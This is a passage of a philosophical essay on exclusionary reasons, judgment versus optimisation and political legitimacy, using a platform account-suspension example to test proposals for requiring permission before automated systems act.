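
### Excluding a reason and outweighing it

A side constraint takes away options, but the legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some considerations take away reasons instead. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he defined an exclusionary reason as a reason to refrain from acting for some other reason. *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (Kiesewetter 2024) discusses one of Raz's examples in detail. A man called Colin has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's education solely in their son's interests. He is choosing between a private school and a state school. If he picks the private school, he won't be able to leave his job to write the book he longs to write. He is also prominent locally, so other parents may copy him, including some who can hardly afford the fees.

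Suppose we could put numbers on these reasons. The son's interests count 4 for the private school. The book counts 3 for the state school and the effect on other parents counts 2, so the state school is ahead by 5 to 4. But the promise excludes the book and the other parents, which leaves 4 points for the private school and none against it. On the usual reading of Raz, Colin should then choose the private school, even though the balance of all his reasons favours the state school.

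The promise doesn't have to be very weighty to have this effect. If it only added 3 points to the private school, that school would win by 7 to 5, but the result would reverse if Colin wanted to write his book much more. If the promise excludes the book, how much he wants to write it makes no difference, even if the book is worth 30 points. He can still consider a discovery that the private school would make his son miserable, because the promise doesn't exclude the son's interests.

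In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) explains how Raz used this idea to account for obligations. On Raz's view, some obligations are "protected reasons", which combine an ordinary reason to do something with a reason not to be guided by certain considerations against it. This would explain why an obligation can be binding without being especially strong. A promise to meet a friend for lunch may give way when an elderly relative urgently needs help, even if helping is not itself obligatory. But the promise could still exclude a modest reason such as a preference for eating at home.

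Excluding a reason is also different from showing that it was never any good. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* describes Kelly, who is thinking about eating a tasty hamburger. If somebody has put something rotten in it, the burger is no longer tasty, so Kelly loses that reason to eat it. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is still tasty, but its taste doesn't count. Similarly, American judges tell juries to ignore an illegally obtained confession, even though it may be reliable evidence of guilt.

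A weakness of Raz's definition is that it concerns the reasons people act *for*. Adams points out that a promise to collect a friend from the airport is a promise to turn up, not to have a certain motive. It is also doubtful that people can choose their motives at will. Kiesewetter defends the view that we ought to do whatever the balance of reasons favours, and distinguishes cases by whether the agent can satisfy both the exclusionary reason and the reason that tips the balance. Colin might satisfy both by sending his son to the state school for its music teaching rather than for the sake of his book. Such an exclusionary reason restricts his motives without changing which school he ought to choose. Kiesewetter argues that when an agent can't satisfy both, the reason that tips the balance defeats the exclusionary reason.

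Adams avoids the problem by dropping motives from the definition. On his account, an exclusionary reason disqualifies a fact from counting towards a particular kind of choice. Colin has undertaken to choose based on his son's interests, so the book doesn't count, whatever he is thinking about. This describes the promise better, but it also brings exclusion closer to comparison. Colin still picks the school with the most support among the remaining reasons, and a defender of comparison could get the same result by giving the book a weight of zero. But the defender would have to explain the zero by Colin's promise, because how much he wants to write the book wouldn't explain it.

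Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never requires exclusionary reasons. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* raises the worry that a good person should be moved by moral reasons, which is hard to reconcile with excluding them. For example, a judge who felt no reluctance to impose a mandatory minimum sentence on someone who deserves leniency would seem callous. Raz could reply that the excluded reasons still exist, which is why the judge regrets the sentence. That fits the experience of following a rule better than saying that the rule outweighed mercy, since the judge never had the authority to weigh them.

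### Options a decent person does not consider

Some actions don't occur to people as options. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that a person may find certain courses of action unthinkable, and may consider it dishonourable or absurd even to treat them as alternatives. For example, a hospital director who needs to save money might consider closing a ward, borrowing, or delaying repairs, but she wouldn't consider killing a patient and selling his organs. If she had listed that option and ranked it last, with a huge negative value, we would think worse of her, even though she would have made the same decision.

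In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams describes a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might defend him by showing that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams replied that a husband who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that seeing her in danger would be enough to move him. The objection applies as much to people who believe in moral rules as to people who calculate consequences, because the unnecessary thought is a check on whether the action is permissible.

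An obvious objection is that people's sense of the unthinkable is unreliable. Many people once found interracial marriage unthinkable, and their refusal to consider it protected a prejudice. Consequentialism can also explain the hospital director's attitude. Chappell notes that people who care only about outcomes can still endorse firm rules, because fallible agents often miscalculate. A director who never considers killing patients will save time and make fewer disastrous mistakes than one who regularly considers it.

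Williams's defenders can accept that people should sometimes examine their taboos, in a seminar or when changing a law, without treating the forbidden act as an option the next time money is short. The consequentialist explanation is harder to dismiss, since consequentialists can recommend the same character that Williams admired. But it makes the director's refusal depend on her calculations being unreliable. If she learned that they were excellent, she would have a reason to start including the patients' organs, and most of us would hope that she still left them out. The example gives good support to the claim that a decent person's values already restrict the options she considers, but less support to the idea that those values are always right.

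Williams also thought that some situations might be too monstrous for moral reasoning to provide an answer. Portmore mentions this as a way for believers in side constraints to deal with catastrophes. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save a whole country, the killing might be neither permissible nor impermissible. That would preserve the claim that such killings are never permissible, but it would not help the person who had to decide.

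### Permission as a separate step in automated systems

Two recent proposals apply a similar idea to automated systems. Liu separates judgment, which settles whether a system should act at all, from execution, which carries out a decision, and from optimisation. For Liu, judgment must come "prior to and outside" the set of alternatives from which an optimiser selects.

Liu objects that automated systems usually act unless somebody stops them. Even where people review decisions, the system can often go ahead without their answer. Liu would reverse the default, so that no action happens until it has been judged permissible. The proposal is mainly for actions with irreversible effects, in areas such as power grids, finance and weapons. Liu doesn't specify what the judgment should be based on, or who should make it.

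Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, defines the permission step more precisely, as a list of required conditions that each either hold or fail. A decision may proceed only if all of them hold. The conditions depend on the field, but might include sufficient context, proper authority and proportionality. Lavi calls the rule non-compensatory because success on one condition can't make up for failure on another. Requiring a student to score at least 50 in every subject is non-compensatory, whereas requiring an average of 50 is compensatory, because a 60 in one subject can offset a 40 in another.

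Lavi's main example is a platform that wants to disable an account immediately. The software has flagged the account repeatedly, its activity resembles known abuse, its history is suspicious, and the model's confidence is high. These four signals produce a score high enough for suspension. But nobody has verified the context. Someone might have taken over the user's device, or a group might have coordinated false reports. Lavi's rule therefore blocks the suspension, and the platform has to ask for more information or refer the case to someone else.

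### Whether a score can replicate the rule

Lavi supports the proposal with a theorem, which states that a compensatory scoring system is not equivalent to a rule with required conditions. The scoring system gives each feature x of a decision a value between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight w that is zero or more, and adds up the results. It allows the decision if the total reaches a threshold θ:

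w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ ≥ θ

The proof uses a decision that fails one required condition but scores very well on everything else. If the other scores are high enough to reach the threshold on their own, the decision passes even though the rule forbids it. Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can solve this problem.

But the other features can't always reach the threshold. Suppose there are three yes-or-no conditions, each with a weight of 1, and the threshold is 3.

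| Conditions that hold | Score | Does the score allow it? | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Any two | 2 | No | No |
| Any one | 1 | No | No |
| None | 0 | No | No |

The score and the rule agree in every case, so the theorem is false as a general claim. It holds only for scores that can reach the threshold when a required condition has failed.

Weights can also handle an optional signal. If we add the model's confidence as a fourth feature with a weight of 1, a decision that meets two conditions with full confidence scores 3 and passes. We can fix this by giving each condition a weight of 2 and raising the threshold to 6. Two conditions and full confidence then score only 5, while three conditions are enough by themselves. If the platform also requires confidence of at least 0.9, it can set the threshold at 6.9.

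These examples fit the paper's definition of a compensatory scoring system exactly, and we have changed only the numbers. Lavi makes an exception for a scoring system that someone has turned into an explicit system of hard constraints, and might say that the examples fall under it. But if a score stops counting as a score whenever it gives the right answers, the theorem is true by definition, and engineers can learn nothing from it about what scores can do.

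The claim is stronger when the conditions are measured by degree. Suppose the strength of the evidence and the proportionality of the response each get a mark from 0 to 1, and both must be at least 0.8. A weighted sum of the two marks cannot reproduce this rule. It would have to allow marks of 0.8 and 0.8 but reject 1 and 0.7, which requires the second weight to be more than twice the first. Rejecting 0.7 and 1 requires the first weight to be more than twice the second, and both cannot be true. To follow the rule, the platform has to turn each mark into a pass or a fail before adding them. Lavi's warning therefore applies to designers who simply average their measurements.

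In the account example, however, the score combines flags, similarity, confidence and history but leaves out verification of the context. The problem is therefore the omission, not that good results elsewhere compensated for a lack of verification. A rule with required conditions would have the same flaw if its designers left verification off the list.

### Required conditions and feasible sets

A more basic objection to both proposals is that optimisation already allows for required conditions, as constraints. Liu mentions constraints in defining optimisation, and Lavi even calls the set of decisions that meet every condition a "feasible region". An engineer can therefore include the required conditions in the optimisation problem so that the system gets no credit for exceeding them.

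It may not matter whether the permission check comes first. If the options and their values are fixed, the platform can remove forbidden options and rank the rest, or rank everything and take the highest option that isn't forbidden. With a rule against suspension before verification, it will ask for verification either way. The order does matter if the optimiser submits only its highest-ranked option. On the platform's original figures, that would be suspension, worth 7. A check that only blocked this would leave the platform doing nothing, worth −9, even though asking for verification was permissible and worth 5.2. Lavi partly avoids this by letting a blocked decision lead to a request for information. But the example shows that a separate permission step can produce a worse result than including the same conditions in the optimisation.

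The designers could reply that their default makes a difference. An ordinary optimiser can ignore a consideration that nobody has modelled, whereas a system built on Liu's proposal can't act until someone has approved the action. This is a sensible precaution when acting is irreversible and waiting is safe. But an engineer could build the same default into a feasible set by treating every condition as failed until someone has shown that it holds. Waiting also isn't always safe. If a power grid must disconnect some customers within seconds to prevent a wider blackout, a system that waits for approval may cause irreversible damage. Liu accepts delay in order to keep people responsible for irreversible actions. Nozick's sheriff could always satisfy his constraints by refraining, but only because they were all prohibitions. A grid operator with a duty to maintain supply can breach that duty by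 doing nothing.

Their other reply is that the authority to permit an action should lie outside the optimiser. An engineer who can adjust the optimiser's objective may also be able to relax its constraints, but can't grant permission alone if an outside body has to approve each action. Two systems could then have the same feasible set and still differ in who is entitled to change it. This difference is real, but it concerns the division of power, not the kind of reasoning. The outside body could decide by estimating the expected utility of acting and of refraining, and Liu allows algorithmic analysis to contribute to the judgment.

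Liu comes close to conceding the point: "The quality of judgment is an optimization problem." The proposal deals only with the authority of judgment, which Liu calls a problem of governance. Suppose the official who approves a machine's actions decides each case by tossing a coin. The system still satisfies Liu's requirements, because the right person makes the decision at the right time and the machine can't act without it. To explain what is wrong with tossing a coin, we need a standard for judging well, which Liu leaves to optimisation.

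## The case that judgment decides what the problem is

An official who has to approve a machine's actions needs to know what each action is. "Suspend an abusive account" and "lock a theft victim out of her own account" might describe the same click, and she could reasonably approve the first and refuse the second. The platform's table also depended on a description. Before the staff could enter any figures, somebody had to sort the possibilities into abusive and innocent, list three options, and decide what would count as a good result. Some philosophers and designers hold that judgment lies in this earlier work, and that optimisation can start only once it is done. This view doesn't require believing in rights or side constraints.

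### Applying a rule to a case

The oldest argument for this view comes from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which defines judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. Kant argued that rules cannot replace this ability, because applying a rule about how to apply rules would also take judgment. Suppose a platform forbids harassment, and a manager tells a new moderator that this means repeated, unwelcome contact that a reasonable person would find distressing. The moderator now needs to know what a reasonable person finds distressing. The manager can write another rule about that, but its words will need interpreting too, and at some point the moderator has to look at forty sarcastic replies and decide whether they fit.

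Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still misapply them, because they lack either the talent or practice with real cases. He thought that examples sharpen judgment, but that they seldom match a rule exactly and that people who rely on them get used to treating rules as formulas.

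The regress shows that nobody can apply every rule by consulting another one, so something has to end the series. Kant concluded that this must be a talent, but it need not be. A program can flag anyone who sends more than forty replies to the same person in an hour without a further rule about how to count, because its circuits just do the counting. A follower of Kant can answer that counting replies is different from recognising harassment, and that somebody had to decide that the count was a fair substitute. This is a good answer, but it moves the judgment from the individual case to the design of the rule, where one person may exercise it once on behalf of millions of users.

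Kant later gave judgment a second role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that determining judgment starts with a concept and places a particular case under it, while reflecting judgment starts with the case and looks for a concept. The moderator who asks whether forty replies amount to harassment is using determining judgment. Suppose she then notices that hundreds of strangers have each sent one fairly polite message to the same person, who is now afraid to open the app. No single message breaks a rule, and she may have to invent a category, such as a "pile-on", before anyone can write a rule against it. Kant connected reflecting judgment with beauty, with purposes in nature, and with the way scientists sort living things into genera and species. Reflecting judgment matters for optimisation because a decision table has columns only for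 possibilities somebody already has a concept for.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt took reflecting judgment as her model for politics. She thought political opinions were like judgments of beauty, which people expect others to share even though they can't prove them. She held that a person judges well by imagining how a matter looks from other people's positions, and that her judgment is valid only for the people whose positions she has considered. Arendt's essay *Lying in Politics* (1971) is about the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that had just leaked to the press. She wrote that the officials involved "did not judge; they calculated". In their memos, she noticed, they attached percentages to the risks and returns of each action. They also tended to offer three options, two of them extreme, which made the middle one look like the logical solution.

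Her point about the three options is stronger than her complaint about the percentages. A moderate policy will beat two unacceptable ones however accurate the percentages are, and comparing the three doesn't show that there might be a fourth. A bad estimate, however, can be corrected by a better calculation. The officials who drew up those lists of options were also exercising judgment in Kant's sense, and they did it badly, so having a person set the problem doesn't guarantee that the problem is sensible.

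### Problems that arrive without a definition

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planners at Berkeley, thought that most problems in public policy were of this unsettled kind. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, which have no definitive formulation. Poverty was one of their examples. If people are poor because the regional economy is weak, the problem is a shortage of jobs, but if they lack skills, it lies partly in the schools. Each diagnosis points towards a remedy, so a planner can't define the problem first and look for solutions afterwards. She also has no complete list of possible solutions, and she usually stops because time or money has run out, not because she knows she has finished. She can't experiment freely either, because a city that builds a motorway to see whether it helps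 can't later undo all the effects.

Decision theory can handle some of this. A planner who doesn't know why people are poor can give each diagnosis a probability, and she can count irreversibility against an option. But rival diagnoses often come with rival aims. Two planners could agree on every probability and still be working on different problems, if one wants fewer people to fall below a certain income and the other wants a smaller gap between rich and poor.

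The American philosopher Donald Schön called this earlier work problem setting, as opposed to problem solving. Engineers know how to build a road once somebody has decided which road to build, but that decision involves geography, money and politics. If the finished road destroys a neighbourhood, they again face a situation their techniques don't cover. In "The Design Process", a chapter of Howard's *Varieties of Thinking* (1990), Schön used the term "design structure" for a representation of a problem together with the rules for working on it. One of his illustrations is a treatment programme for fluid in the lungs, which lists five treatments and explains how they interact. For example, a patient who has taken the heart drug digitalis should get diuretics and a potassium test, and should also get potassium if the level is low. A computer could follow these instructions even though nobody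 knows the test result in advance.

A patient with several diseases may not fit any such programme, and the doctor then has to reconsider what she is treating. Schön observed that well-formed problems usually appear late in a design, after people have tried things, learned from the results, and argued about what they are making. He thought theorists of rational decision begin at this late stage and mistake it for the whole process.

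In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out that a recipe looks like a program but would be one only if cooks had a completely unambiguous language and were identical in everything to do with cooking. A cook works out what "a pinch of salt" means for each cake, while an engineer building a cake machine has to choose one weight in grams for every cake. So the machine can calculate only because somebody has already interpreted the recipe. Weizenbaum also believed that computers ought not to make certain decisions, such as a judge's, even if they could make them well. The recipe example doesn't support that claim, which is about who should decide.

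### Questioning the categories

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a slightly different distinction, between judgment and "reckoning". In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he used "reckoning", a word he borrowed from Thomas Hobbes, to mean manipulating representations that a system receives as input. Before anyone can reckon, somebody has to "register" the world, which means dividing it into objects, properties and relations. People do this partly according to their interests and projects, and Smith thought no single scheme was right for every purpose. Judgment, for him, includes checking whether a scheme suits the circumstances and replacing it if it doesn't.

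His example is a cup of coffee that appears to leap two inches into the air. Because he knows that cups don't leap, he would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had jostled the desk, or that there had been an earthquake. If no ordinary explanation worked, he might start to wonder whether his way of dividing up the world was wrong. By contrast, when a program that can only label accounts "abusive" or "innocent" is given a stolen account, with a blameless owner and abusive posts, it can lower its confidence but can't report that neither label fits.

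Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, extend Smith's distinction to values. They argue that reckoning can include values only as fixed inputs, whereas judgment involves finding out which values are relevant. In their example, the COVID-19 pandemic, some countries let figures such as infection rates and hospital capacity dictate their measures, while others kept questioning the data in their models and weighing the social and economic consequences. The second approach may well have been wiser, but an optimiser also weighs consequences. The difference was that these countries were willing to revise their models while using them.

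Smith also thought that a system with judgment must have something at stake and must care about the truth. Neither seems necessary for the argument about setting problems, since a committee with neither could still notice that the categories "abusive" and "innocent" leave out stolen accounts. Smith also accepted that some game-playing programs were learning to register the world for themselves. His argument therefore gives good support to the claim that someone or something must choose the categories, but much less to the claim that a person must. How far current AI systems can choose categories is an empirical question.

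### What a model has already settled

Laufer and colleagues trace these choices through the parts of an ordinary optimisation problem. One part is the decision variable, which is whatever the decision-maker can set. By choosing it, the modeller also decides what to treat as beyond the decision-maker's control. In one of their examples, a transit authority has to choose a motorway toll and the number of lanes to reserve for cars with several passengers. It might choose the number of lanes first and then calculate the best toll. But the toll affects how much people drive, which affects how useful the reserved lanes are. The authority could do each calculation correctly without discovering that it should have made the two decisions together.

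A constraint rules out some options but has no influence on the choice among the rest. Laufer and colleagues compare it to a diet that forbids added sugar, which doesn't help the dieter choose among the remaining foods. This matters when the constraint represents a moral aim. Their main case is a law that requires a new housing development to include a certain number of rent-stabilised homes. A developer who maximises profit will tend to build exactly that number.

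Some invented figures show why. Suppose a building has 100 flats and costs 300. An ordinary flat brings in 5 and a rent-stabilised flat brings in 1. With s stabilised flats, the profit is

5(100 − s) + s − 300 = 200 − 4s

Every stabilised flat reduces the profit by 4, so if the law requires at least 20, the developer builds 20 and earns 120. Suppose a public housing agency puts up the same building. Its objective is to provide as many stabilised flats as possible, and its constraint is that it must not lose money. The profit reaches zero at 50 stabilised flats, so the agency builds 50.

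| Who builds | Objective | Constraint | Stabilised flats | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer | Profit | At least 20 stabilised flats | 20 | 120 |
| Public agency | Stabilised flats | No loss | 50 | 0 |

Both builders care about money and both provide affordable homes, but each treats as a constraint what the other treats as the goal. Laufer and colleagues make the same comparison between private bus companies that must serve poor neighbourhoods and a public service that maximises access within a budget. The city could also get 50 flats from the private developer by raising the legal minimum to 50, but it would have to know the developer's costs. The developer would still have no reason to build a fifty-first flat if costs fell.

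Making a value the objective can also cause trouble. Laufer and colleagues observe that a car company whose only objective was safety would keep its cars parked, because a car is safest when it isn't moving. In practice, companies more often treat safety as a constraint and pursue speed, comfort and profit within it. An objective can also measure the wrong thing. Health systems apply one type of risk-scoring program to 200 million Americans a year to decide who should get extra care. Its designers trained one version to predict patients' future costs, not their needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so the program recommended fewer of them for help.

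These cases explain why Laufer and colleagues object to using "optimal" as a justification. The word is incomplete unless the speaker specifies a decision and a goal, and phrases such as "an optimal economic policy" specify neither. Someone can also decide first and construct a problem to fit the decision later. A company that has already decided to close a factory could produce a model that counts wages and leaves out the cost of losing experienced staff. Even a model built in good faith with a sensible goal can mislead. When investors tried a well-known mathematical method for diversifying their portfolios, it often did worse than dividing the money equally, because it put too much into the assets whose returns they had estimated least accurately.

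Laufer and colleagues think that modellers have to justify their choices on grounds other than optimisation, though they don't conclude that optimisation is always improper. But showing that modellers make choices doesn't show that they couldn't optimise them. The city could compare legal minimums of 20, 30 and 50 and pick the one with the best results. A defender of the comparative view will ask why the city couldn't settle the rest of the problem the same way.

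### Setting the problem as one more choice

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon developed this reply in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Schön's account of the book starts, as Simon did, with a problem in which everything is known. The task is to find the cheapest diet that contains no more than 2,000 calories a day, supplies enough vitamins, and includes rutabaga no more than once a week. Given a list of foods with their prices and nutritional contents, the standard technique of linear programming will find the answer. Simon then considered problems without a complete list of options. An architect can't generate and compare every possible building, so she has to search for good ones, and some ways of searching are better than others.

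On this view, thinking of options has both benefits and drawbacks. The platform's best option so far, suspending the account, is worth 7 points. Suppose another hour of discussion would take staff time worth 0.3 points and would have a 40 per cent chance of producing an option worth 8. The expected gain is 0.4 points, so the staff should keep talking. If that time were worth 0.5 points, they should stop and suspend the account.

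Schön objected that theorists who separate generating options from selecting them leave the main thing unexplained. They usually treat generation as random combination or systematic search, and either way they assume that the elements and the criteria come with the problem. But one of his own examples suggests that blind variation can achieve a lot. The architect Christopher Alexander wrote about Slovakian peasants who were famous for their beautiful shawls but, in his view, had no special gift for design. They could recognise a bad shawl and avoid repeating it, and over the generations that was enough. When new chemical dyes arrived in the early twentieth century, the shawls immediately became crude.

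The shawls are good evidence that a process without insight can produce something that looks like the work of insight. But the process took generations and was too slow to adapt to a sudden change in materials. It also relied on the weavers to recognize a bad shawl. They didn't need to understand design to do this, but they did need a standard that didn't come from the search.

Leonard Savage offered a more ambitious way to include problem-setting in decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he imagined a "grand world" containing every possibility relevant to a person's life. Anyone who took the proverb "look before you leap" seriously would choose a single plan for all of it. Savage thought this was ideal but impossible, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. Instead, people ignore most distinctions and make decisions in "small worlds".

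His example is a man named Jones, who is deciding between a sedan and a convertible at the same price. In Jones's small world, owning the convertible is a definite outcome, but in a larger world it is a gamble whose value depends on things like whether he takes a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of the holiday, and the convertible is worth 10 to him if he goes and 4 if he doesn't. Its average value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. If the sedan is worth 6 either way, he should buy the sedan. Jones can reach the same conclusion in the small world by valuing the convertible at 5.8 and the sedan at 6, without considering the holiday.

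A small world can accurately summarise a larger one, in which case someone who uses it loses nothing. But Jones can check the figure of 5.8 only by looking at the larger world, which the small world was supposed to save him from doing. Savage did most to show that rational choice is maximisation, yet he admitted that he had no criteria for selecting small worlds. He suspected that selecting them was a matter of judgment and experience, for which nobody could state complete general principles.

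### When a new possibility turns up

Unlike real people, Savage's agent has thought of everything in her grand world. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models an agent who discovers new possibilities. She may discover a new action, a new consequence, or a new link between an action and a consequence she already knew about, as an earlier version of the paper explains. She still ranks lotteries over the old outcomes in the same order, so her utilities for those outcomes don't change, and neither do the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Someone who considered rain twice as likely as sun will still do so after it occurs to her that it might snow. Ordinary Bayesian learning eliminates possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, and this model does the reverse.

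Suppose somebody at the platform thinks of a new option, to freeze the account and telephone the holder. Its result depends on whether the holder answers, which made no difference to the original options. Each of the two old possibilities therefore divides in two. The model requires the probabilities of the two abusive cases to add up to 0.9 and those of the two innocent cases to add up to 0.1, which keeps the ratio of nine to one, but it doesn't determine how to divide each total. The staff guess that a third of abusive holders and four fifths of innocent ones would answer.

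| Possibility | Old probability | New probability | Value of freezing and telephoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive, answers | 0.9 for both abusive cases | 0.30 | 6 |
| Abusive, doesn't answer | | 0.60 | 10 |
| Innocent, answers | 0.1 for both innocent cases | 0.08 | −1 |
| Innocent, doesn't answer | | 0.02 | −20 |

The new option has an expected utility of 1.8 + 6 − 0.08 − 0.4 = 7.32, so it beats suspension, which is still worth 7. But the result depends on the guess about abusive holders. If more than about 42 per cent of them would answer, and perhaps talk their way out of trouble, suspension is the better option again. The staff can use the model to carry over their old opinions, but they have to make this new guess themselves.

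Discovering a new explanation creates a deeper problem. Suppose the staff realise that a thief might have taken over the account. They value suspending a stolen account at −5, because it stops the abuse but locks out the owner, and asking for verification at 8, because the owner can use it to get the account back. They could treat theft as a third possibility with a probability of 20 per cent, and reduce the probabilities of the other two in proportion. Or they could reason that a theft victim is an innocent holder, so the probability of theft must be part of the 10 per cent they had already given to innocence.

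| How the staff classify theft | Abusive holder | Innocent holder, no theft | Stolen account | Suspend | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | 7 | 5.2 |
| A third possibility | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 5.76 |
| A kind of innocence | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

Both approaches keep the ratio of nine to one, but they lead to different decisions. On the second approach, suspension is the best option however the staff divide the 10 per cent. That seems wrong, because the abusive posts that made them suspect the holder might have come from the thief. Once the staff learn that theft is possible, they should think the holder more likely to be innocent than before, so the ratio should change.

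The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson make this objection with an example in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they could be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never crossed your mind. You have seen nothing new, but you now think it more likely, relative to an affair, that they are simply good friends, even though you had already considered both possibilities.

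Defenders of the model can say that the suggestion makes you aware of a party, and that you also learn from it that a party would be a natural explanation. Schipper distinguishes between reading the rule as a way of updating beliefs over time and reading it as a consistency condition that isolates a change of awareness from a change of information. On the second reading, the fixed ratio is a baseline that you can depart from when you learn something. This defends the mathematics, but the staff still have to work out how much they have learned from thinking of theft, and the rule about ratios doesn't help them with that.

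People can also prepare for surprises. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to agents who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and who assign these a probability and a utility. Suppose one in ten of the platform's past suspensions involved something that nobody had listed. The staff could reserve 10 per cent for the unknown and reduce their other probabilities in proportion. Suppose they also assume that a surprise would make suspension as bad as suspending an innocent person, at −20, and verification worth 0. Suspension is then worth 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3 and verification 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68, so they would choose verification without having thought of theft. This is a success for the comparative view, because the 10 per cent comes from their records rather than guesswork. People can allow for gaps in their list of possibilities, though doing so doesn't tell them what is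 missing.

### Whether the reply starts a regress

Anyone who wants to optimise how a problem is set needs a list of ways to set it and a standard for comparing them. The staff who asked whether to talk for another hour relied on a 40 per cent chance of finding an option worth 8, and somebody had to estimate both figures for an option nobody had thought of. To optimise those estimates, they would need another model with its own inputs, and if they insisted on optimising every stage, they would never reach a decision about suspending anybody.

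A sensible defender won't insist on this, and can stop at a habit, a trained instinct or a rule of thumb that has usually worked, much as Kant's moderator eventually stops consulting rules and looks at the replies. The regress therefore shows that not every part of a decision can result from optimisation in that same decision. It doesn't particularly support the claim that a special faculty of judgment ends the regress, because any process that doesn't depend on further calculation would end it equally well.

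It also doesn't show that some part of the problem is permanently beyond optimisation. Every optimisation takes some options and categories for granted, but a later one can compare those with alternatives. Most of the examples above are of this kind. The transit authority can combine its two decisions next year, and the platform can add a column for stolen accounts. Schön's designers, who learn from each attempt, could be improving their problem in this way. For options and descriptions, then, it seems fairer to conclude that nobody has optimised them yet than that nobody could. The difference matters less when the first attempt is irreversible, as when Rittel and Webber's city may discover the right way to think about its motorway only after it has demolished the houses.

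The objective is a harder case. Suppose the city is deciding whether its building should maximise profit or affordable homes. The private plan wins by 120 to 0 on profit and the public plan wins by 50 to 20 on affordable homes, so each objective comes out ahead when it is also the standard. There are exceptions, such as a shopkeeper who makes more money when she concentrates on her customers instead of on money, but she still judges the change by profit. The city could judge both plans by something more general, such as the welfare of all its residents. Welfare would then be its real objective, and a critic could ask why the city chose it.

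The defender can appeal to the representation theorems, but these start from the city's existing preferences, so they can't help a council that is still making up its mind. Optimisation therefore can't supply at least one part of the problem, the most basic objective, without presupposing an answer. This conclusion is narrower than Arendt's or Schön's, and it leaves open how people should choose their basic aims, whether by argument, by tradition or by tossing a coin. Choosing an aim also remains different from deciding that an action is permissible, since a developer who has thought carefully about what a building is for may still have no right to evict the people who live on the site.

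## The case that legitimacy depends on who decides and how

Suppose the developer has found the best possible use for the site. Her plan would give the residents better flats elsewhere and make room for three hundred more families, and the council's plan is clearly worse. She still can't send her staff to remove the residents, whereas the council perhaps could, after a public inquiry. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that being right about a decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it. Others think that only good results can give anyone that right, so they would also settle who decides by comparing results.

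### A service that nobody ordered

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates two questions about the state that he thinks most political philosophers now treat as one. The first is whether the state is justified, meaning morally acceptable and better than having no state. The second is whether it is legitimate, which for Simmons means that it has an exclusive right to impose new duties on particular people, to have them obey, and to use force when they don't.

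He compares the state to a business. Suppose a firm washes every window in a street and charges £20 for work worth £50 to each household. The firm benefits the street, and its willing customers have no complaint. But it can't bill a household that never hired it, even though that household would be £30 better off after paying.

Simmons's argument, which follows the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, runs roughly like this:

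1. A legitimate state has a right to impose duties on particular people and to enforce them.
2. People are naturally free, so nobody acquires such a right over them except through the right kind of dealings with them, above all their free and informed consent.
3. An institution's good qualities are not dealings with anyone.
4. Therefore, an institution can be justified without being legitimate.

Simmons thinks a state is legitimate only for those who have consented to it, so it can be legitimate for one resident and not for her neighbour. He thinks no existing state has the consent it needs, and concludes that none is legitimate without qualification. Murder is still wrong, as it was before there were states, and he thinks people usually have moral reasons to support just institutions. But those reasons apply to every just state, so they give a citizen no more reason to pay taxes to her own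 than to contribute to a needier one abroad.

Kant disagreed because he thought that nobody's rights are secure without a common system of law. He concluded that everyone has a duty to live under one, and that anyone who refuses threatens their neighbours. If he is right, the argument that justifies the state also shows that it is legitimate. Simmons answers that one peaceful refuser does little harm to a society that is already secure, and that a duty to join some state isn't a duty to join any particular one. His reply is convincing about a hermit but less so about two people who dispute a boundary, because if one of them rejects every court, the other can settle her rights only by force.

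The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Few people have consented to their government, so anyone who is confident that some governments may collect taxes has a reason to doubt that consent is necessary. Simmons doesn't accept loyalty as a substitute for consent, because a government could produce it by indoctrination. On his view, the platform may have a better claim over its users than a state has over its citizens, because users at least clicked to accept its terms, though their consent may not have been informed.

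### Being right and being the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) also denies that good decisions establish a right to rule, but his argument doesn't rely on consent. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at identifying the better ones. He calls the inference that those people should rule the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that you need an operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your agreement.

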